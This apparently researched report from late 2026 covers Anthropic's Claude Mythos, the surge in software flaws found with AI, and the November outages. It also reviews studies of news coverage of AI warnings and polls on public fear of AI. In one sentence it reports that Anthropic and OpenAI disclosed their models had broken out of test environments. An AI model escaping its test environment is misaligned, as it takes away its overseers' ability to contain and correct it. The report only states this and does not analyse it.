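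The workload had grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws exposed by Mythos. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that security teams do not always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, added that the person who approves a patch sees the AI's recommendation but may not see which other systems the patch will affect.

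This explanation fits some of the outages much better than others. For the banks and the NSA, the evidence comes from unnamed sources and a senator's office, and the NSA itself mentioned only maintenance. The FAA's trouble began while a contractor was installing a router, which has no obvious connection with AI. Microsoft did blame a fix, but the fix was four months old and had failed in combination with two other problems. Hanson pointed out that no federal agency had published an account of the outages as a group. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the body most likely to have done so, had been without members since the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025.

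Some coverage was less careful. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Fortune promoted the article with a line that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", though in that remark Mullin named AI as the cause without mentioning an attack. A day later, Forlini explained in the same magazine that AI had probably contributed by finding so much to repair.

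### More flaws, but how much more danger?

Researchers record publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, whose entries are called CVEs. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites another tally, which stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The increase sped up during the year, and October brought 17,049 new entries, nearly four times as many as the previous October.

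Nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused, because the entries do not record whether AI found the flaw. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thought AI caused most of it. IBM counted a 578% rise in flaws disclosed in products from several large suppliers but warned that its data did not prove a direct cause. The timing fits Bressers' view, and it is hard to think of another change in 2026 that would have doubled the total so quickly.

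Only a small part of the record can be traced to Mythos. By 9 November VulnCheck had attributed 442 of the year's CVEs, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. In April the company had announced thousands of serious flaws. Partners may have repaired some without crediting Anthropic, and others may still have been waiting for a patch, but the difference is large enough that Anthropic should explain it. KIberblick attributed the rest of the surge to many researchers and companies searching code with AI tools. That supports both the sceptics' claim that Mythos was one capable model among several and Anthropic's forecast that others would soon catch up.

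A flaw does harm only if somebody uses it, and most are never used. Lichtenberg cited an analyst who wrote that "twice as many CVEs does not mean twice the danger." The analyst had counted the CVE records again and found that the number of flaws flagged for urgent repair had not grown much.

Other measures are less reassuring. Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%, but if the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. The three measures define danger differently, which probably explains some of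 the disagreement. Depending on the measure, the threat grew only a little or roughly doubled, while the number of catalogued flaws more than doubled.

Attackers also became faster. VulnCheck calculated that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times reporter who called the situation a "vulnpocalypse", gave a figure of minus seven days, which would mean attackers typically strike a week before a fix exists. Lichtenberg found that the public data were less dramatic.

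Anthropic had stressed its model's ability to find zero-day flaws, but Google did not see a flood of new zero-days. Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly developing ways to exploit particular high-risk flaws, and thought they might be using AI to learn how from patches and announcements.

Anthropic's milder warning, that AI would speed up the exploitation of software flaws, seems to have been partly right. Attackers exploited more flaws and did so sooner, though Google was cautious about how much AI had contributed. Anthropic's more severe warning, of grave damage to economies, public safety and national security, is unresolved. The November outages are not evidence for or against it, because they were not attacks, and Anthropic gave no deadline and has never offered the model to the public without safeguards.

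### Second thoughts

On 19 November Isaac Saul, a journalist who runs the political newsletter Tangle, wrote that the outages had him "reevaluating my previous writing". He began by going back to the Mythos announcement.

Marcus sounded very different in November than he had in April. After the halt to flights left him stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, he published *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026). He blamed badly written AI-generated code, AI agents with unrestricted internet access, and criminals and governments using AI in attacks. He gave himself credit for an earlier prediction in Politico that the largest cyberattack in history would soon occur, calling it "largely correct" except for the year, but he did not return to his verdict on Mythos.

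That was generous, because the organisations had denied that the outages were attacks, and the attack he did describe, in which hackers had reportedly put malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations, was serious but not obviously the largest ever. Still, his two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. In April he had doubted that one company's model was an immediate threat but still wanted governments to prepare. If most of the new flaws came from many different AI tools, he could have been right both to play down Mythos and to worry about AI and security in general. But a reader who had followed only his advice not to panic might have been surprised by the second essay.

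By late November, little scepticism was left among the people reporters were calling. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, the Axios journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and security, including both enthusiasts and critics of AI. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. VandeHei and Allen did not name most of these people, and some of them presumably sell protection against such attacks, the incentive that Swire and Martin had pointed out. Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, said it was managing its clients' money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". A fund has a reason to get this number right, because it loses money if it prepares for the wrong future.

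### Was the delay worth it?

Defenders had nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable to repair real flaws. Each of the 442 entries credited to Anthropic is a vulnerability that an attacker might otherwise have found first, even if the total is far smaller than Anthropic led people to expect.

But most flaws are never exploited, so many of the repairs will have prevented nothing, and no one has identified an attack that would have succeeded without Project Glasswing. It was also hard to tell how much harm was prevented by repairs for the year 2000 bug.

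Nine weeks was also too short to fix all the flaws. Almost none had a patch in April, and Bank of America was still adding staff to work on them in October. The partners were among the richest companies in the world, while a small hospital or town council would have had to wait for its suppliers to provide patches. The safeguards on Fable therefore mattered more than the delay, because they were supposed to hold attackers back while the repairs continued.

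Glasswing partners Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were among the first to get Mythos, and all three had outages in November. Those outages don't show whether Glasswing worked, because it was meant to prevent attacks rather than outages, and failures at very large companies attract more notice. A useful comparison would look at break-ins at similar organisations with and without early access, but no one has published one.

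If the reports about the banks and the NSA are right, the rush to fix flaws also cut some customers off from their money and took the agency's network offline. Steinhauer thought the disruption was worth it. He compared it to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. Quiggin had argued that, for most systems, people should have left the year 2000 bug alone until something failed. That advice is riskier here, because attackers look for the places where a software flaw would do the most damage, and no one was doing that with the year 2000 bug.

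On this evidence, the delay was a reasonable precaution, but its value is unresolved and may stay that way, like the value of the year 2000 repairs, unless somebody investigates. On 17 November, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced a bill to create a board that would investigate the causes of major software failures. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

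## How news coverage of AI warnings changed

Critics blamed the press for exaggerating the danger of Mythos, as other critics had with GPT-2 seven years earlier. A few striking headlines cannot show whether coverage as a whole became more alarming, so researchers have collected thousands of articles and counted what was in them. News about the dangers of AI grew enormously, mainly because there was more news about AI overall. Most AI coverage remained favourable, and only a small part of it was about extinction.

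### Far more articles, somewhat more alarm

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 for those with at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk words, such as "threat" or "fear". The share of articles that matched rose about 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, and climbed most steeply after 2022.

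The count includes some articles that have nothing to do with AI's dangers, because a reporter can mention AI in one paragraph and the risk of a recession in another. Shen used software to sort the articles into 18 topics and read 20 leading articles on each. In four topics, three or fewer of the 20 articles discussed any harm from AI. The count also can't show whether reporting on AI became more worried, since a newspaper that writes ten times as much about AI will write more about every side of it.

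*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a person giving a warning. Two people then read 400 sentences containing danger-related language, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger.

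| | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, per month | 132 | 842 |
| Share of those articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences in which AI was the danger | 31 to 35% | 64 to 67.5% |
| Danger-related sentences about a vague or very broad threat from AI | 13 to 16% | 28 to 30.5% |

(The ranges in the last two rows give the two readers' separate figures.)

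Multiplying the first two rows gives about 50 articles a month with danger-related language before ChatGPT and about 377 after, a 7.6-fold rise. The growth in AI coverage alone would have produced a 6.4-fold rise.

Warning language also became about three times as common relative to everything else the software labelled. Ryazanov and colleagues interpreted this as a shift towards caution and "perhaps even alarmism". But the period they studied ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement and two months after the letter asking for a pause. Reporters had more warnings to report, so the increase does not show that they had become more alarmist themselves.

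The doubling of vague threats is more troubling, because nobody can later check a reference to "the dangers of AI" the way they can check a specific warning. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites an earlier study of five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, which found that journalists discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks but were generally more specific about the risks.

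Over a longer period, the change in tone was small. For the master's thesis *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used word-counting software to analyze 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while language about the future became more hopeful. Paluch had expected both to become more positive. The thesis covers only articles that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it misses those that referred only to ChatGPT and may understate the change after 2022.

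Worldwide coverage also looks favourable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission and the European Parliament, covers 293,729 articles on generative AI that mainstream outlets published between January 2022 and July 2025. Software rated fewer than 30% of them negative, and positive was the most common rating throughout the period. A negative rating did not always mean a warning, because some of the headlines rated negative were about insolvent companies and a shortage of investment.

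### Which dangers, and whose voices

Extinction is a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list and categorize the harms in each article. The model found at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

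| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Society, including jobs, politics and deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Effects on people's minds, including over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Threats to humanity's existence | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

The existential category, which includes loss of control over AI, covers about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the AI articles collected. These figures are approximate because the model's sorting agreed only moderately well with human readers' sorting. They also combine the months before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, so they cannot show how the statement affected coverage. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation, examines extinction coverage in Britain through a close reading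 of selected articles. This method can show whose views reporters left out, but not how often they wrote about extinction.

Outlets with different politics stressed different dangers. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential threats in 9.1% of their articles about harms, and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. A companion study of 12,385 articles from six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that American outlets also differed within the same category of harm. When covering failures of AI safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems with guardrails that were easy to break. When covering misuse, right-leaning outlets wrote about fears that the government would make AI "woke", and left-leaning ones about fears that AI would spread extremist content. Americans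 who complain about AI scare stories may therefore be reacting to quite different stories, depending on which outlets they read.

Both studies under-represent newspapers that charge for access. The researchers could download only 26% of the articles they wanted for the larger study and 17.5% for the smaller one, partly because of paywalls.

The best evidence on whom journalists quote is older than GPT-2. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and their colleagues at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third drew on industry sources, mostly senior executives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That was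 nearly twice as many as drew on academics and six times as many as on government. Elon Musk alone appeared in 12% of articles. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

Brennen pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporters. A generalist with an hour can write up a company's announcement much more easily than check it, whether the company is promising a cure or warning of a disaster.

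A few people also supply much of the expert comment. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to such experts. When someone as prominent as Hinton changes his mind, a great deal of coverage is likely to change too.

Evidence from outside the English-language press is thinner. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's comparison of The New York Times with the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less straightforward hype than they had been led to expect. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as inevitable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães thought this served large technology companies, because it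 left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether. If he is right, even a frightening article can help the industry by presenting AI as inevitable.

National interests may also influence coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish coverage, cites research finding that Canada's mainstream outlets were reluctant to cover AI controversies while the country was promoting its AI industry.

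Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, call the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI "relatively small", and their own data end in 2024. Shen's data extend the furthest, to December 2025. All these counts stop before the Mythos announcement, the September resignation and the November outages, so any account of how the press behaved in 2026 has to rely on individual articles.

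### From a hedged statement to a flat headline

A warning usually loses its qualifications gradually, and the speaker may be the first to leave some out. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the signatories of the extinction statement kept it to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* was more cautious than the headlines that followed, describing a risk that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence".

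A headline editor has to fit the news into about ten words. The New York Times headlined Roose's (2023) report "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn." The headline is fair by most standards, since it keeps the word "risk" and makes clear who was warning. But it changed "could pose" to "poses" and "future AIs" to "A.I.", which many readers would have taken to mean the chatbots they already used.

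Other outlets then wrote their own versions. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war* attributed to the companies a comparison they had not quite made. The signatories wanted AI risk to be a priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics, but they did not say it was equally bad.

Keeping the hedges in a headline does not always help readers judge the risk. The Columbia Journalism Review's examples of hyperbolic headlines included one in which the "Godfather of AI" said that AI "could kill humans" and that there "might be no way to stop it". Both claims are hedged, but "could" covers anything from one chance in a million to near certainty, and most readers will remember the killing rather than the hedge. Conditions are easier to drop than hedges because they take more words. Amodei dropped his own condition about safeguards when he summarised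 his testimony aloud, before any reporter had written about it.

When the harm fails to appear, critics tend to check the shortened version of the warning. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a group that campaigns against AI's harms, Jones (2026) wrote that "unimaginable risks were imminent" five years ago, three years ago and last month, and that none of it had come to pass. As an example of an imminent risk, he linked to a news report on the extinction statement. The statement gave no date, so he was refuting a forecast that its signatories had not made. People also relied on a shortened version when they mocked OpenAI for calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release".

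The original speakers are then in an awkward position, because "I only said it could happen" sounds like an excuse even when it is true. They are partly to blame, since anyone who publishes a single sentence containing the word "extinction" can guess that headlines will use it. These cases show how a possible outcome comes to be reported as a prediction, but not how often this happens, because none of the content analyses compared headlines with the statements behind them.

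### Criti-hype

Some critics think AI companies benefit from frightening claims about their products. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, popularised the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He was complaining mainly about academics, journalists and film-makers who criticised technology companies. In his view, they accepted the companies' boasts that their products were astonishingly powerful, and added only that this was terrible. He thought this made the critics look important and gave the companies confirmation that their products worked.

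Critics of AI companies have since applied the term "criti-hype" to the companies themselves. Jones defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Critics also call the warnings a distraction. Goudarzi (2023) reported that, on the day of the extinction statement, the linguist Emily Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to draw attention away from data theft, energy use and bias.

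The available evidence weighs against the claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found no such distraction. News article counts fit their result, since journalists wrote about harms to society seven times as often as about threats to humanity's existence. But the counts cannot show what reporters would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction.

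The charge that AI warnings are advertising is harder to settle. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made the case in Fortune that October, a month after Coxon's resignation. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argued that investors have bet so much on AI that it will pay off only if people use it in every part of their lives. To justify that bet, he argued, AI has to seem immensely powerful, and nothing seems more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, which he joked "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf."

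Serazio thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that it helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to. He does not say that the danger is invented. His argument is harder to refute than the usual accusation because it doesn't depend on Coxon being insincere, but it does need evidence that warnings increase sales or investment. Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement, but a much better model would have raised it even if the company had never mentioned danger.

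Serazio's own research offers a reason for doubt. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In the commercials he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. If fear sold AI to the public, companies would presumably use some of it in their advertisements. Serazio could reply that the warnings are meant for investors rather than customers, but that would make the joke about work emails much weaker.

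### What a worried company would do differently

A company would warn about its product whether it wanted publicity or was afraid of the product, so the warning is poor evidence of motive. The company's other behaviour should be better evidence.

A company interested only in marketing would warn about abilities that customers might pay for, such as finding software flaws, but would have little reason to publicise embarrassing failures. Anthropic and OpenAI did both in 2026, when they disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Anthropic also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Mythos, whereas a company interested only in marketing would avoid outside tests that might weaken its claims.

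Withholding a product is weaker evidence of worry than it seems. The company loses sales, but the product also looks more exclusive, and the model might not have been ready to sell anyway. Requests for regulation, such as Amodei's in 2023, are also ambiguous.

The strongest point against the companies is that they have kept building more powerful systems. They may be afraid of falling behind their rivals, as Coxon said, but a company with no fear of AI would also have kept building. Their conduct fits a mixture of worry and self-interest better than either one alone.

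Marketing is least able to explain warnings from people with little to sell, such as Coxon and the professors who signed the extinction statement, though they may still want attention or influence. Jones's better objection is that Coxon gave few details and no evidence for his claim that AI might wipe out humanity, which is a problem whatever his motives.

A commercial motive also cannot show that a warning is false. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, but crime figures, not locksmiths' income, show how common burglary is. The motive does justify giving less weight to a seller's unsupported claims. Anthropic stood to gain from the claim that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and the claim held up when the UK institute tested the model. Reporters can use a source's financial interest to decide which claims to check, but they still have to check them.

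### What newsrooms changed

By 2026 some journalists were checking claims about AI. Scientific American compared the UK institute's results with Anthropic's claims about Mythos, and NPR ran its own tests of chatbots against ordinary search engines. After the midterm elections, CNA asked why AI advertisements had not swayed voters, and Saul reviewed his own earlier writing about AI. Commentators also compared new warnings with old ones. Serazio began his October essay with what sounded like that autumn's panic, then revealed that he was describing the letter of March 2023.

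None of the content analyses measured how common these habits are, and the habits are not entirely new. The Next Web criticised the headlines about GPT-2 in detail soon after they appeared in 2019. Coverage in 2026 also had many lapses. One newspaper, for example, claimed that scientists had used Anthropic's models to develop biological weapons. Jones complained that interviewers let people put the chance of extinction at 10, 20 or even 30% without asking where the number came from. He did not count the interviews, so his complaint is an impression, as is the belief that newsrooms have become more sceptical.

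Media critics also disagree about which way the press leans. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that journalists have been far more extreme about AI than they were about social media. When its author asked prominent AI reporters why, one answered that people intuitively understand how much more AI could do than Facebook. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen accepts that some coverage focuses heavily on killer robots but thinks such stories are the exception. He cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that news organisations covered AI as an economic story and judged it largely positively.

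Both complaints can be true, because a reporter who repeats a company's promises without checking them may well repeat its warnings unchecked too. Nielsen quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who asked why news organisations hype AI without looking in their archives to see what they wrote decades ago. Those archives would contain failed promises as well as failed warnings. Jones recalls that in 2004 Bill Gates expected spam to disappear within two years, and that about fifteen years ago Elon Musk said a man would walk on Mars within ten years.

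It is unknown whether reporters treat AI companies' promises and warnings with equal suspicion. The 2018 British study found that reporters seldom challenged promises, but it did not examine warnings separately, and later studies mostly counted topics and tone. A fair comparison would take equal numbers of promises and warnings from the same companies and count how often the reporter quoted someone who doubted the claim or asked for an independent test.

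## What polls show about fear of AI and trust in those who warn

Polls can show whether public opinion about AI's dangers changed, which article counts can't. But pollsters have to repeat the same question to measure change, and on AI they seldom have. Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, calls such comparable data "rare". The few repeated questions, nearly all of them American, show that concern jumped in 2023, held steady or eased for about two years, and had risen again on several measures by 2026. Trust in the businesses that develop and use AI was low throughout and fell in 2026.

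### Three measures of concern

Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan American research organisation, has asked six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good. The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It put this question to 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and to 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023). It surveyed another 1,110 adults in late 2024, and MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported the result.

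| | More concerned than excited (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 36% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | – |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

(Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021.)

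Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has barely moved since. The question may explain some of this stability, because it measures how many people lean towards concern, not how strongly they feel it. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

The other two measures fell after 2023 and then recovered. YouGov reported in mid-2025 that concern about extinction had grown since March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026, concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but had hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The figure for all Americans has therefore probably passed its 2023 level, unless people in the political middle became much less worried.

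### Did worry fall after the false alarms?

If false alarms made people stop believing in a danger, concern should have dropped after each one. Nobody can check this for GPT-2 or for the deepfake warnings of 2018 to 2020, because none of these questions goes back that far. For the later cases, the nearest readings are these:

| Apparent false alarm | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction warnings, spring 2023 | AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46%, April 2023 | 36%, late 2024 |
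| Election deepfakes, November 2024 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 51%, August 2024 | 50%, June 2025 |
| Disappointment with GPT-5, August 2025 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February to March 2026 | 39%, June to July 2026 |

Only YouGov's figures look like a loss of belief, and chance is unlikely to explain them. Between November 2023 and late 2024 concern fell by 7 points. For two random samples of those sizes, the margin of error on the difference is

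1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,989 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points. Pollsters also give some answers more weight so that the sample matches the population, which might raise the margin to nearly 5 points, still less than the fall.

The decline was temporary, and its timing fits a false-alarm explanation. A year and a half had passed since the extinction statement without a catastrophe, and the low point came three weeks after a US election that deepfakes had not disrupted. But the belief that AI is harmful in general also fell in Gallup's polls between 2023 and 2025, and trust in businesses' use of AI improved. Americans seem to have been warming to AI as a whole, perhaps because they were getting used to ChatGPT. YouGov first asked its question 12 days after the open letter calling for a pause, so it has no reading from before the warnings, and its 46% may have been a brief peak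 that the letter helped cause.

The summer of 2025 is a better test, because the White House's AI adviser publicly declared the pessimists wrong after GPT-5 disappointed many users. Public concern did not fall. Pew's figure stayed about the same, and Gallup's rose by 8 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted in the days just after GPT-5's launch, found that 32% of Americans expected AI to have positive effects on society. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), from January, found that 26% did. People might have become even more worried if GPT-5 had been a great success, but there is no sign that their disappointment with it reassured them.

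The best evidence on Mythos comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same 1,241 people twice. The first round ended on 20 March, before Anthropic announced the model. The second began on 16 June, four days into the government's ban, when people had had time to hear both the warning and the charge that it was hype. Between the rounds, the share expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative fell by an average of 1.4 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. A large overall change in either direction is therefore unlikely, though the warning could have frightened some people while the backlash calmed others. The question was also about the next ten years in general, so it could have missed a change in views about hacking or Anthropic.

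All these readings predate the midterm elections and the computer failures of November 2026.

### Jobs, data centres, use and politics

Even where concern clearly moved, the dates alone cannot show that a warning moved it, because much else was changing at the same time.

More people came to expect AI to take jobs. Pew found that the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

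Among young adults, negative views of AI and fear of job losses have risen together. According to Gallup, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, and the share who expected it to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Both shares rose more than they did in the population as a whole. People starting their careers have reason to dislike a technology that may take their first job, whether or not they have heard of Jacob Coxon or Claude Mythos. But job fears do not explain all concern about AI. In mid-2025, YouGov recorded more concern about extinction even though the share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen.

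Opposition to new data centres in people's own area also rose, from 49% to 61%, between Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, while expectations about AI in general hardly moved. The reasons were mostly local. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% of the 1,397 adults surveyed in March opposed an AI data centre in their community. Among these opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Anger about electricity bills may well lead some people to tell pollsters that AI does more harm than good.

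*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's report on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half used chatbots, far more than in the summer of 2024. If familiarity were enough to reassure people, concern should have fallen. Annenberg did find that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But heavy users may have liked AI more to begin with.

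Opinion changed most along party lines. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure was still 46%. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively shifted the same way. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, the share who doubted this ability fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats.

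Donald Trump returned to the White House between these surveys and opposed slowing AI down. Democrats may have grown more afraid partly because they distrusted the president overseeing the technology, while Republicans may have grown calmer because they trusted him. That would help explain why concern about extinction rose among liberals but not conservatives, although both groups had been exposed to the same warnings and false alarms.

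### The polls of autumn 2026

Several polls about AI appeared in the month after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could do so. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a poll by the news organisation Politico, apparently the same one, and took it to mean that most Americans believed the warnings of AI's own leaders. "Terrified" is a strong word for people who see a moderate risk, and they may have agreed with the warnings for reasons other than trust in those leaders.

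CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults surveyed were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. Most (86%) supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, while 9% opposed them. Given four options for what American companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Yet even after weeks of news about AI escaping control, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about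 AI agents doing it by themselves.

In a poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

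Most of these questions were new, so the answers can't be compared with opinion before September's warnings. Quinnipiac repeated one question, and the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Pew had also found in February that about two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, though it let people answer that they were not sure. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern, from a poll of 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. September's warnings may have made people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing how they expected AI to affect their own lives.

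In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar rise after a week of warnings that September. King's College London (2026) had surveyed 2,000 people in the UK between 16 and 22 April, shortly after the Mythos announcement. In that survey, 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. A single survey cannot show whether the announcement had added to people's doubts about AI.

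### "Concerned", "likely" and "most important"

How many Americans fear that AI will cause human extinction depends heavily on how a pollster asks:

| When | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Early 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? (YouGov) | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
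| May to June 2026 | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? (The Argument) | 27% likely |
| May to June 2026 | Which two issues matter most to you? (The Argument) | 6% named AI |

(The questions are paraphrases.)

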